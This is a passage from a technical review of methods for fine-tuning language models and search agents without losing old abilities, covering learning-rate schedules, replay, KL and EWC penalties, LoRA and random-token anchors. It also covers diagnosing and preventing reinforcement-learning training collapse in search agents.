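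A lower learning rate is not always safer, however. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one epoch of SFT on Qwen3-14B-Base reduced instruction following from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The run at the lower rate was also much worse at mathematics. It may have stopped after the model had begun to copy the form of the new answers but before it could use that form well. A second epoch repaired the mathematics but hardly changed instruction following.

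A fixed low rate can also learn too little when the data contains many unfamiliar words or facts. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, address this with FINCH, a schedule that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. Under plain gradient descent, they show that the forgetting caused by one small step has an upper limit roughly proportional to

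η√L,

where η is the learning rate and L the current loss. The reason is that a poor prediction produces a large gradient, and a large gradient can move the model's other predictions further. FINCH holds the product steady by setting

η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max),

where L̄ is a running average of the loss, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and η_max is 5 × 10⁻⁵. With η_base at 10⁻⁵, the schedule works like this:

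| Average loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (10⁻⁴ without the cap) |

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on learning facts about invented authors, on chemistry and on following instructions in Galician. These are the results for the invented authors:

| Model | Training | New-task accuracy | Average change on four old tests |
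|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary SFT | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT, small fixed rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | FINCH | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH reduced the total drop in old-test scores across both models and all three tasks from 61.9 points to 3.9, a 93% reduction. But the researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its new-task score, a practice Joshi and colleagues criticize. Ordinary SFT might have done much better with a forgetting budget, and nobody has compared FINCH with SFT tuned that way.

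The theory also fits the experiments only loosely, because they used Adam, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient than those of plain gradient descent. And FINCH may work less well on agent data than on new facts. Format labels in trajectories are easy to predict, so they could lower the average loss, and thereby raise the learning rate, while the model still has much to learn about choosing queries. A developer could compute the average loss, L̄, from the reasoning and query tokens alone, though this is untested.

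### Demonstrations, a reward, or both

Two findings hold up despite the dispute. Badly chosen settings caused much of the forgetting that researchers had attributed to SFT, and on-policy training still protects old abilities over a wider range of settings than SFT does. It is uncertain how much this protection would help a search agent, because none of these comparisons involved training an agent on long search trajectories.

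**If only demonstrations are available**, SFT with small batches and a forgetting budget is the sensible first choice because it takes little compute and is easy to repeat. The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on text from a large Qwen model caused broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, although the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned and so had more to lose. If no SFT run learns enough within the budget, SDFT is worth the extra compute for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Before trying it, the developer should check that adding a demonstration to the prompt improves the starting model's answers.

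**With only a reward**, RL is the natural choice if the starting model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, about 90% of groups of five contain no success and give GRPO no learning signal. Groups of 64 reduce that share to 27%, but require 64 attempts per question instead of five. An alternative that takes less compute is to sample new attempts at the start of each epoch, keep the successful ones and run SFT on them. With either method, good scores on old abilities don't guarantee readable text, since an outcome reward allows language drift.

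A developer can **combine SFT and RL** by using a short SFT stage to teach the search format, then switching to RL once most groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest SDFT for the first stage but did not test the combination. The developer should run the old-ability tests after each stage and set one limit on the total drop in scores across both. If the SFT stage lowers scores by eight points and the RL stage causes no further loss, the agent will still be eight points worse than the starting model.

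## Protecting other abilities during training

If a model loses too much of its old ability even with gentle training settings, the developer's main options are to mix general examples into the training data, penalize movement away from the starting model, train only a small set of added weights, or keep part of the agent frozen. Each option requires more data or computation, or limits how well the model learns the new skill.

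In *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three of these options under SFT. They trained Llama-3.2-3B separately on programming, mathematics and reasoning, and averaged its general knowledge scores across the three runs.

| Training | Programming | School mathematics | Commonsense | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.8 | 9.8 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
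| Ordinary SFT | 45.1 | 58.8 | 76.1 | 48.9 |
| SFT with general data mixed in | 44.5 | 55.6 | 76.0 | 51.0 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 44.6 | 55.3 | 71.1 | 54.5 |
| SFT with LoRA | 31.7 | 45.6 | 74.0 | 55.0 |

The KL penalty preserved nearly all of the general knowledge but reduced new skill by between half a point and five points. LoRA preserved slightly more general knowledge but learned much less programming and mathematics. Its weaker learning may be partly due to the settings, because Wu and colleagues list one learning rate per model size, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single run. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B model, even LoRA prevented less than a third of the loss in general knowledge.

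### Replay

Replay means mixing earlier or general training data into the new data. If the general share is p, the average loss becomes

(1 − p) L_task + p L_general.

A weight change that helps the task but damages general text now raises part of the loss, so training pushes against it.

The share of general data mixed into fine-tuning can be small. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text with between 0 and 5% of pretraining data mixed in. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining data, and recommend mixing in 1% as a rule of thumb. Doing so hardly affected the loss on the new text. In one run, 1% was only about 600,000 tokens (1% of 1,800 steps, each with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens).

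Their 1,500 runs fit a formula for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E.

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay divides the middle term by (1 + Bp)^α. With p at 1%, the fitted constants give these results:

| New text | B | α | Middle term divided by |
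|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28 |
| Program code | 1,512 | 0.61 | 5.5 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2.0 |

Replay helped most when the new text was unlike the pretraining data. Agent trajectories contain fixed labels and pasted search results, so in this respect they are probably closer to the mathematics problems than to Wikipedia. Adding more general data does not reduce the constant E, which is about 0.05. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of having lowered it.

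Replay can fail if the developer has too little general data, because in a long run the model overfits to the few passages it sees repeatedly and forgets the rest. The 1% rule is also based on small models without instruction training, and on their loss on web text, which doesn't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests or formats tool calls correctly. The *AgentTuning* mixture, by contrast, was 80% general conversation. For a search agent, 1% is a reasonable minimum to try, with a larger share if tests show that old abilities have declined.

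A fixed share may also be too weak at some points in training and too strong at others. Wu and colleagues adjust the weight λ of the replay loss using H, the entropy of the model's predictions on general text:

λ = 0.5 + 5 |H − H₀|, up to a maximum of 10,

where H₀ is the starting model's entropy. A shift of 0.1 nats doubles the weight from 0.5 to 1. When they trained Qwen3-8B on all three tasks at once, its general knowledge score was 74.6 with this method and 61.6 with fixed replay. For Gemma2-9B, the difference was only half a point. Entropy is a cheap signal, but a model that swaps one confident habit for another can keep the same entropy while its text changes completely.

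Developers who fine-tune an open model rarely have the data its makers used for instruction tuning. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had the model write a substitute:

1. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued with a request of the kind it had learned to expect, and they collected 100,000 of these.
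2. Llama, GPT-4 and a large Qwen model each wrote three answers to every request.
3. The same three models scored all nine answers, and the best one went into the dataset.

They then trained Llama on a mix of 83% general data and 17% medical questions. The scores below are averages over four general tests.

| General data in the mix | Average | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model, no training) | 39.00 | 23.34 |
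| GenQA, the worst of eight public datasets | 35.91 | 15.41 |
| Evol-Instruct, the best of the eight | 38.81 | 22.30 |
| Llama's requests, one answer each from Llama | 38.81 | 23.11 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine answers | 39.21 | 23.29 |

Badly matched general data can evidently do harm itself, since a mix containing GenQA lowered the model's score in hard mathematics by a third. The simplest self-written data did as well on average as the best public dataset, and the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which public dataset is best. Ding and Wang tested only one model and report neither medical scores nor a run on medical data alone, so their results compare sources of replay data but don't show how much forgetting replay prevented.

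There is a mathematical reason to expect self-written answers to be safe. If the answers y come from the starting model π₀, with no filtering, the average SFT loss on them is

−E[ln π(y|x)] = KL(π₀‖π) + a constant.

The KL divergence is at its minimum before training begins, so replay answers from the original model have no effect on the weights, on average, until the model has changed. Answers from another model would already affect the weights at the first step.

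For the question-answering agent, the replay data should include requests that need no search, such as the one for the Python function, in the same prompt format the agent will have in use. Otherwise the model could learn to search whenever a prompt has that format.

Replay also works alongside RL. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO-ptx, which added a loss on pretraining text to the PPO updates. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, describe this as effective but say it needs a complicated system to feed in the data.

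### Penalties on change

A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from the starting model's:

loss = L_task + β E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))].

β sets the strength of the penalty, and the average runs over some set of texts x. The choice of texts largely decides what the penalty protects.

In RL, the texts are usually the agent's own attempts at the task. Penalizing departures from the starting model on these texts discourages language drift, because the starting model gives strange queries a low probability. The fluency reward in the translation game had a similar effect, but used a separate language model. However, the penalty also resists changes the developer wants, and it doesn't measure how the agent would respond to a request for code. Kumar and colleagues trained models with GRPO and a penalty of this kind, and in one case the score on an unrelated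 test still fell by 36%.

If a penalty on changes to the model's predictions is computed on general text, it doesn't directly resist the new skill. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, used such a penalty while teaching small models an invented verb, "blorked", from a handful of sentence patterns. At every update they drew 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000, taken from Wikipedia and books, and penalized any change in the predictions for those sentences. The right penalty strength was hard to guess, so they searched values from 1 to 5,000 together with the learning rate. They also tested each model on 50 sentences with ordinary verbs and discarded the models that did badly. They did not train models without the penalty, so their results don't show how well it works.

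A KL penalty requires the starting model's predictions, which usually means keeping a second model in memory and running it on every batch. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, GRPO with the penalty took 37% longer per step than a related algorithm, GSPO, without it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, penalizes changes in the weights instead:

loss = L_task + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)².

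θ_i is a weight, θ_i⁰ is its starting value, and F_i estimates how much the old abilities depend on it. The developer computes F_i once, before training, as the average squared gradient of ln π₀(y|x) on text that represents those abilities.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, set out the reasoning that leads to penalties of this form. After a small change Δ in the weights, the old loss is approximately

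L(θ⁰) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. Pretraining ends near a minimum, so g is close to zero and the last term accounts for the forgetting. H has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store. The average product of gradients, called the Fisher information matrix, approximates it, and EWC uses only the diagonal entries F_i.

The KL divergence from the starting model has the same approximation, ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix. EWC is therefore roughly a KL penalty that needs no second model during training. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their starting values. Suppose a single weight θ controls whether the agent begins its query with "Sydney", with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then F is p(1 − p) at the starting value of θ.

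| Probability of "Sydney", before → after | KL(π₀‖π), nats | EWC's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the agent has lost a habit it used to follow almost every time, but the approximation is only a sixth of the true divergence. When p is near 1, small changes in θ barely change it, so F is tiny and the habit gets little protection.

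Kumar and colleagues found that RL needed only about 120 of its 600 steps to move the weights outside the region where the approximation behind elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is reliable. EWC protected one of their 2-billion-parameter models well, but in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the score on a document-reading test fell from 64.4 to 3.8.

### LoRA

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

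W = W₀ + (α/r) AB.

α is a scaling constant, and r is the rank. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, A is 4,096 × r and B is r × 4,096. With r = 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W₀, or 0.8% as many.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of commonsense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of programming problems and averaged 54.5 on the forgetting tests. LoRA with a rank of 256 solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7. LoRA's solutions were also more varied and closer to the original model's, which is encouraging if a fine-tuned agent starts all its queries the same way.

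The pattern was less clear with other data. On programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less, while ranks of 16 and 64 learned less. On mathematics instructions, LoRA at rank 256 scored 56.7 on the tests of earlier abilities and full fine-tuning scored 55.9, so LoRA gave almost no extra protection. Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for mathematics.

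Later work has revised the title's claims about both learning and forgetting. On learning, Hugging Face's developer guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 2025 finding from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured LoRA run can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

Results conflict on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though it could cause more at high learning rates. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the number of new medical answers a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned differed by no more than two between the methods, but the model forgot 286 old answers with LoRA and 264 with full fine-tuning.

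Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for part of the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues had compared each method at the learning rate that taught the new skill best. Liu and colleagues considered the whole range of rates, and for every LoRA checkpoint they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This result required full fine-tuning to use the same type of optimizer as pretraining, which is Adam for most open models. The result agrees with the finding that gentler settings remove much of the forgetting in SFT. However, their test on a 7-billion-parameter model used mathematics instructions, where the 2024 comparison had also favored full fine-tuning. They tested programming only on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

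*Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) comes closest to studying a search agent. It trained models to plan the retrieval steps needed to answer a question about a picture. LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well at planning, but only the LoRA model could still respond properly to ordinary questions about pictures. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning tied the model too closely to the planning instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in RL on mathematics, full fine-tuning cut a 14-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA run of similar size ended at 0.467. The two runs also used different number formats, so LoRA may not be the only reason for the gap.

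LoRA is therefore a sensible default for a narrow agent, mainly because it seems to tolerate badly chosen settings more often than full fine-tuning does. The trained model still needs to be tested on its old abilities. Newer variants of LoRA don't clearly protect those abilities better. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compares six such methods, each tuned separately and run with three random seeds. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. DoRA usually scored slightly higher on the new task but caused somewhat more forgetting, and PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the original weights, often caused even more.

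Developers can combine LoRA with a penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applied a penalty similar to EWC to the LoRA matrices and kept about four percentage points more of the old accuracy. The penalty worked better when the important weights were estimated from a broader set of texts. Developers can also combine LoRA with the larger ε for Adam, but that matters mostly when the output layer is trainable too.

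### Losses that an average hides

Much of the evidence that RL causes little forgetting comes from averages over several tests. Kumar and colleagues show that these averages can be badly misleading. They used Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, at sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for 600 steps of RL on one subject (navigation, medical images or visual puzzles), then tested it on ten benchmarks outside that subject.

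The worst case was the 2-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on medical pictures. It answered 99.8% of the medical questions correctly, but its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell 67% relative to the starting model. Science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the overall average stayed about flat. A test of fluency would have missed the decline, because the model's reasoning was still fluent and well organized even when it described objects that weren't in the picture, jumped to answers or stopped checking its count.

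To expose such losses, they propose the worst-k curve. Like *CapTrack*, it uses each benchmark's change relative to its starting score. The worst-k value is the average of the k lowest changes. The curve shows this value for every k from 1 up to the number of benchmarks, where it equals the ordinary average. Here are invented results for the search agent:

| Test | Before | After | Change | k | Worst-k value |
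|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 30 | −50% | 1 | −50% |
| Other tools | 50 | 45 | −10% | 2 | −30% |
| Following instructions | 70 | 70 | 0% | 3 | −20% |
| Science questions | 40 | 48 | +20% | 4 | −10% |
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | +40% | 5 | 0% |

The average change is zero, even though the agent has lost half of its programming score. That loss is easy to see at the left end of the curve.

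The curve can mislead because percentages exaggerate small changes in low scores, and because picking the worst of many results favors those lowered by random error. If the random error in each change has a standard deviation of three points, the worst of ten results would show an average drop of about 4.6 points even with no forgetting. A 67% fall is far outside that range, but a 3% fall may be due to chance.

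### Anchors made of random tokens

Replay and KL penalties on general text raise the problem of choosing the text. The developer has to guess which abilities are at risk and find examples of them. Kumar and colleagues found that random tokens could do the job instead. Their method, content-free anchoring (CFA), works like this:

1. Generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, picking each token at random from the whole vocabulary.
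2. Run the starting model over them once and store a summary of its next-token prediction at every position. The starting model can then leave memory.
3. At each training step, run the current model over a few of the sequences and penalize the distance between its summaries and the stored ones.

The summary is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probability of each token. If e_v is the embedding of token v, which has d entries, the penalty at one position is proportional to

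w ‖Σ_v (π(v) − π₀(v)) e_v‖² / d.

The penalty is small when probability moves between words with similar embeddings. Suppose "architect" lies at (1, 0), "designer" at (0.9, 0.1) and "banana" at (−1, 0). Moving a probability of 0.4 from "architect" to "designer" gives a squared distance of 0.0032, while moving it to "banana" gives 0.64, 200 times as much. If "designer" and "banana" started with the same probability, KL divergence would be the same for both moves. The weight w is largest where the starting model put most of its probability on a few tokens, and zero where it put all of it on one token or spread it evenly over all of them.

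Random tokens can work because the same weights process all text. A weight change that would damage counting or programming will often also alter the model's predictions on nonsense, so the penalty discourages it. Kumar and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an anchor set protects an ability to the extent that weight changes harmful to that ability also alter the model's predictions on the anchors. Real examples are good at detecting harm to the abilities they represent but may miss harm to others entirely. Random sequences cover more directions of change, but cover each one less efficiently. In the experiments, real examples gave nearly their full benefit with 320 examples. Random sequences were weaker at that number, caught up at 640 and then did better on the worst benchmark.

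These are the changes on the worst of the ten benchmarks with CFA:

| Model size | Navigation | Medical pictures | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | −3.5% | −0.3% | −9.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.1% | −3.6% | −5.5% |
| 8 billion | −3.1% | −1.8% | −4.4% |

Every other method tested on all nine combinations lost at least 36% on some benchmark in at least one combination. Models trained with CFA learned the new subjects about as well as the others did. CFA made each step take 11% longer. It also worked with SFT, reducing the worst drop on one task from 78.8% to 9.1%. On six additional benchmarks, CFA's worst drop was 7.4%, compared with 29.9% for anchors made from real examples. Results on additional benchmarks matter because designers can tune a method, even unintentionally, to the tests they use most.

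The case for using CFA on a search agent is weaker. In four text-only models, RL already caused far less forgetting, so CFA could prevent only a little more. Most results come from single runs, although three seeds on one combination led to the same conclusions. Kumar and colleagues also didn't test whether CFA keeps queries readable. The theory predicts that random anchors can't prevent interference with abilities close to the new task. Protecting those requires relevant examples, which for a search agent might include calling other tools or deciding not to search. A developer could use random anchors for broad protection and a small replay set for the nearby abilities. In a toy experiment with image classifiers, an even mix of real and random anchors retained old skills nearly as well as random anchors alone and learned the new task better.

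### Freezing the query writer

The most direct way to stop RL from changing an agent's queries is to exclude the model that writes them from RL training. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did this for an agent that shops in a simulated online store. One model, BART, wrote search queries, and another, BERT, chose which links and buttons to click. Both were first trained to imitate people, BART on 1,421 pairs of shopping instructions and the searches that people had typed for them.

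Earlier work, including Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, had suggested that training a text generator directly with RL could make its language drift, so Yao and colleagues froze BART during RL. For each search, BART proposed ten queries and BERT learned to pick one, just as it learned to pick a button.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 59.9 | 62.4 |
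| Purchases that met every requirement | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| Score for choosing the right options, such as size | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| Average steps per attempt | 9.4 | 4.8 |

RL raised the average score slightly, but the agent explored fewer products, tried fewer queries and chose the right options less often. Freezing BART, which wrote the queries, kept each query in the style it had learned from people, but the agent still searched less.

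The paper includes no run with an unfrozen writer, so it doesn't show that the queries would have drifted or that drift would have lowered the agent's score. The fear was reasonable given the evidence at the time, which included ActiveQA's finding that a rewriter trained with RL could produce odd questions that got better answers.

The separation prevents the agent from learning better queries, but in *WebShop* these could have added only a few points to the success rate. Yao and colleagues tested different queries with a program that always bought the best product in the results. It succeeded 84.2% of the time with BART's top query, 85.4% with the shopping instruction itself, and 87.8% with the last query a human expert had used. Most of the agent's failures therefore came from its choices among products and options.

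BART saw only the shopping instruction, never the results of earlier searches. This limit would hurt a question-answering agent more. A model with the same limit could search for "Sydney Opera House architect" but not "Jørn Utzon nationality", because the name appears only in the first set of results. Human shoppers in *WebShop* also learned from results. One replaced "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height" with "66 x 66", the style that product pages use.

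Giving the frozen writer the whole trajectory so far would solve this problem, but the agent could still choose only among the queries the writer proposes. If each proposal has a 20% chance of being good, ten independent proposals include at least one good query 89% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they do so only 10% of the time, and RL can't raise that figure because the writer isn't trained. Real proposals resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower. Writing ten queries for every search also takes more computation than writing one.

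In most current agents, a single model writes the reasoning, the queries and the answers, so there is no separate writer to freeze. With LoRA, a developer could get a similar effect by switching off the added matrices whenever the agent writes a query. The starting model would then write the queries, without the need to load a second model. This is untested, and the reasoning before each query could still drift, so the starting model might have to write queries based on reasoning it may not understand.

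## Watching a search agent's training run for collapse

Reinforcement learning can also ruin the agent's performance on the search task itself. This training collapse shows up as a drop in reward, often within a few dozen steps, whereas forgetting shows up only in tests of other abilities. Other measurements can reveal the collapse earlier, because it starts well before the reward falls.

### How often runs collapse

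Of the ten Search-R1 runs in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, one had collapsed by step 200 and nine by step 1,000. The rival method never collapsed. It divides the work among several roles, keeps each response short and rewards each turn separately. Because it differs from Search-R1 in all three ways, the comparison can't show which one kept training stable.

Collapse can come much sooner, and no number of steps is safe for every model and setup. Deng and colleagues saw plain GRPO collapse within 300 steps in all four Qwen2.5 models they trained. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports it at step 40 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at step 58 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at step 292 with a smaller Qwen model.

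### The agent that stopped searching

The agent that stopped searching is a team described in *MultiAgent-OPD*, published in October 2026. One 4-billion-parameter model plays three roles: a Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers look things up and write reports, and an Answerer replies. In one version, the Searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer was right. The table shows how that version performed on the same 1,000 questions during training. The last column is the share correct divided by the share answered.

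| Step | Correct | No recorded search | Gave a final answer | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0% | 1.2% | 64.8% | 42% |
| 200 | 30.9% | 0.4% | 78.8% | 39% |
| 300 | 26.0% | 0.5% | 49.9% | 52% |
| 400 | 21.8% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 22% |
| 500 | 19.2% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19% |

Overall accuracy fell by only about four points between steps 300 and 400 because twice as many attempts now ended in an answer, and some of the guesses were right. Among attempts that gave an answer, accuracy fell by more than half.

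The step-500 model made no recorded searches in 20,000 test attempts, but it still wrote subtasks and search reports in 99.5% of them. It averaged 17.8% over seven test sets, compared with 28.6% for the same team before training.

The paper concludes that rewards for the final answer failed to sustain searching in this setup, but it does not identify which training choice was responsible. The Searchers stopped searching even though the Leader earned a small bonus when they searched. During training, the Answerer gave five candidate answers, and the team succeeded if any was right. That may have made guessing from memory more rewarding, though the paper does not test this. The result comes from one run of a three-role team, so a single agent might behave differently.

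### Correct searches that become less likely

Deng and colleagues trace collapse to a fall in the probability of correct attempts. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already named this effect lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training leaves a correct response less probable than before, or hardly more probable, even though the reward favors it. In a search agent, it develops in four steps:

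1. Right and wrong attempts at a question often begin with equally good searches. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong attempts opened with a search that found the same documents as a right attempt.
2. GRPO penalizes every token in a wrong attempt, including the good opening search.
3. The effect carries over to right attempts, because the model represents similar text in similar ways.
4. As probabilities fall, the model produces more improbable text. Improbable wrong attempts cause larger updates, which lower the probability of right attempts further.

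Suppose one attempt in four is correct, so its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong attempt's is −0.58. Under plain gradient ascent, the push on a token's score is its advantage times (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. If tokens in the correct attempt have p = 0.8, each gets a push of 1.73 × 0.2 = +0.35. If tokens in the wrong attempts have p = 0.4, each gets −0.58 × 0.6 = −0.35. The three wrong attempts make the correct one less likely if more than a third of their combined push carries over to its tokens.

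In one run, the probability the model assigned to correct attempts stayed flat until about step 60 while reward rose. It then fell slowly until step 120, with reward still rising and gradients steady. After that, it dropped sharply, gradients surged and reward fell. Deng and colleagues also applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time, resetting the model after each. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions.

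Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the GRPO loss. It looks at each step of reasoning and searching in attempts whose advantage is zero or positive. If the step as a whole has become less likely than it was under the model that wrote it, the penalty is proportional to

λ Σ max(0, ln π_old − ln π),

where the sum runs over the step's tokens, π_old is a token's probability under the model that wrote it and π its probability now. Only tokens that became less likely add to the sum. With λ = 0, training collapsed at about step 200, and with λ = 0.01 at about step 220. With λ = 0.2, it was still stable at step 500.

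A 7-billion-parameter base model trained with LLDS averaged 0.480 accuracy over seven test sets, compared with 0.350 for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 0.441 with LLDS and 0.336 with GRPO. The GRPO figures are Search-R1's published results, not matched runs. Among 7-billion-parameter models, PPO, which is less prone to collapse, had already reached 0.431, and Tree-GRPO, which samples attempts as branching trees, had reached 0.439. LLDS therefore improved on the best earlier result by about four percentage points.

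### Drift between the sampling model and the updated model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, blame drift between two versions of the model. Developers often sample a batch of attempts and then make several updates from it, so the later updates learn from text that an older version wrote. To correct for the difference, GRPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio

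r = π / π_old.

Suppose a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it, and earlier updates have since cut that to 0.005. The ratio r of the new probability to the old is then 0.01, so the update that would raise the token's probability again has only 1% of its normal strength. GRPO also clips ratios that move too far from 1, but for a correct attempt it clips only ratios that are too high. In a Search-R1 run, Li and colleagues saw the ratios stay near 1 at first and later fall towards zero as the reward declined.

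SAPO, the proposed remedy, adds γ ln r to the training objective, with γ = 0.1, for every token that has a positive advantage and a ratio r below 1. The added push stays at 0.1 however small r becomes. In the example, where the advantage is 1, this is ten times the push that remains under GRPO.

In the headline result, average accuracy rose from 0.336 to 0.442, but the 0.336 again comes from Search-R1's published results. In a matched comparison over 300 steps, accuracy rose from 0.388 to 0.429. With a penalty applied to all tokens, without the two conditions, accuracy reached only 0.398.

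### Noisy credit for single searches

An outcome reward gives every search in an attempt the same credit, whether or not the search helped. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CriticSearch* that learning from this misplaced credit moves the model away from its starting point until training collapses. Their run with outcome rewards collapsed after about 400 steps, with the KL divergence and gradients climbing.

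A second language model, kept fixed during training, reads each finished attempt along with the correct answer and labels every search good or bad. Its labels determine a quarter of each search's advantage, and the outcome determines the rest. Suppose a wrong attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.6 and contains one good search and one bad one. The good search gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.20, and the bad one gets 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.45. In matched runs, average accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions rose from 35.3% to 38.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 31.0% to 34.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. When the second model could not see the correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 36.6%.

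Wu and colleagues measured how often GRPO assigns credit to searches incorrectly. They counted a search as probably correct if every document it found had also turned up in an attempt that answered the same question correctly. By this test, 44% of the searches that GRPO penalized in a 7-billion-parameter model were probably correct. They manually checked 100 searches that met this test and judged 89 of them helpful.

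Wu and colleagues also found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero across attempts, but not necessarily across tokens, for example when wrong attempts are longer than right ones. They suggest that training kept making fluent text with wrong answers less likely, and did too little to make fluent text of any kind more likely. The model's output first mixed letters with stray symbols and then repeated single words.

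Their remedy, CalibAdv, makes three changes. It puts the marker that opens the agent's reasoning into the prompt, so that correct and incorrect attempts no longer pull the marker's probability in opposite directions. It shrinks the penalty on a search by the share of its documents that correct attempts also found, so if that share is two thirds, an advantage of −0.6 becomes −0.2. Finally, it scales up the positive advantages on final answers until they balance the negative ones. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time for the 7-billion-parameter model.

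| Training | Average F1 | Nearly meaningless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 49.15 | Training collapsed |
| Marker moved to the prompt | 52.63 | 7.4% |
| Smaller penalties for good searches | 56.25 | 6.7% |
| Balanced advantages on final answers | 56.70 | 0.0% |

An output counts as nearly meaningless if its perplexity is above 50, meaning its tokens had a typical probability below 1 in 50. Balancing the advantages eliminated the garbled text but raised F1 by less than half a point, so the benefit would be hard to see from F1 alone.

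### Where the explanations compete

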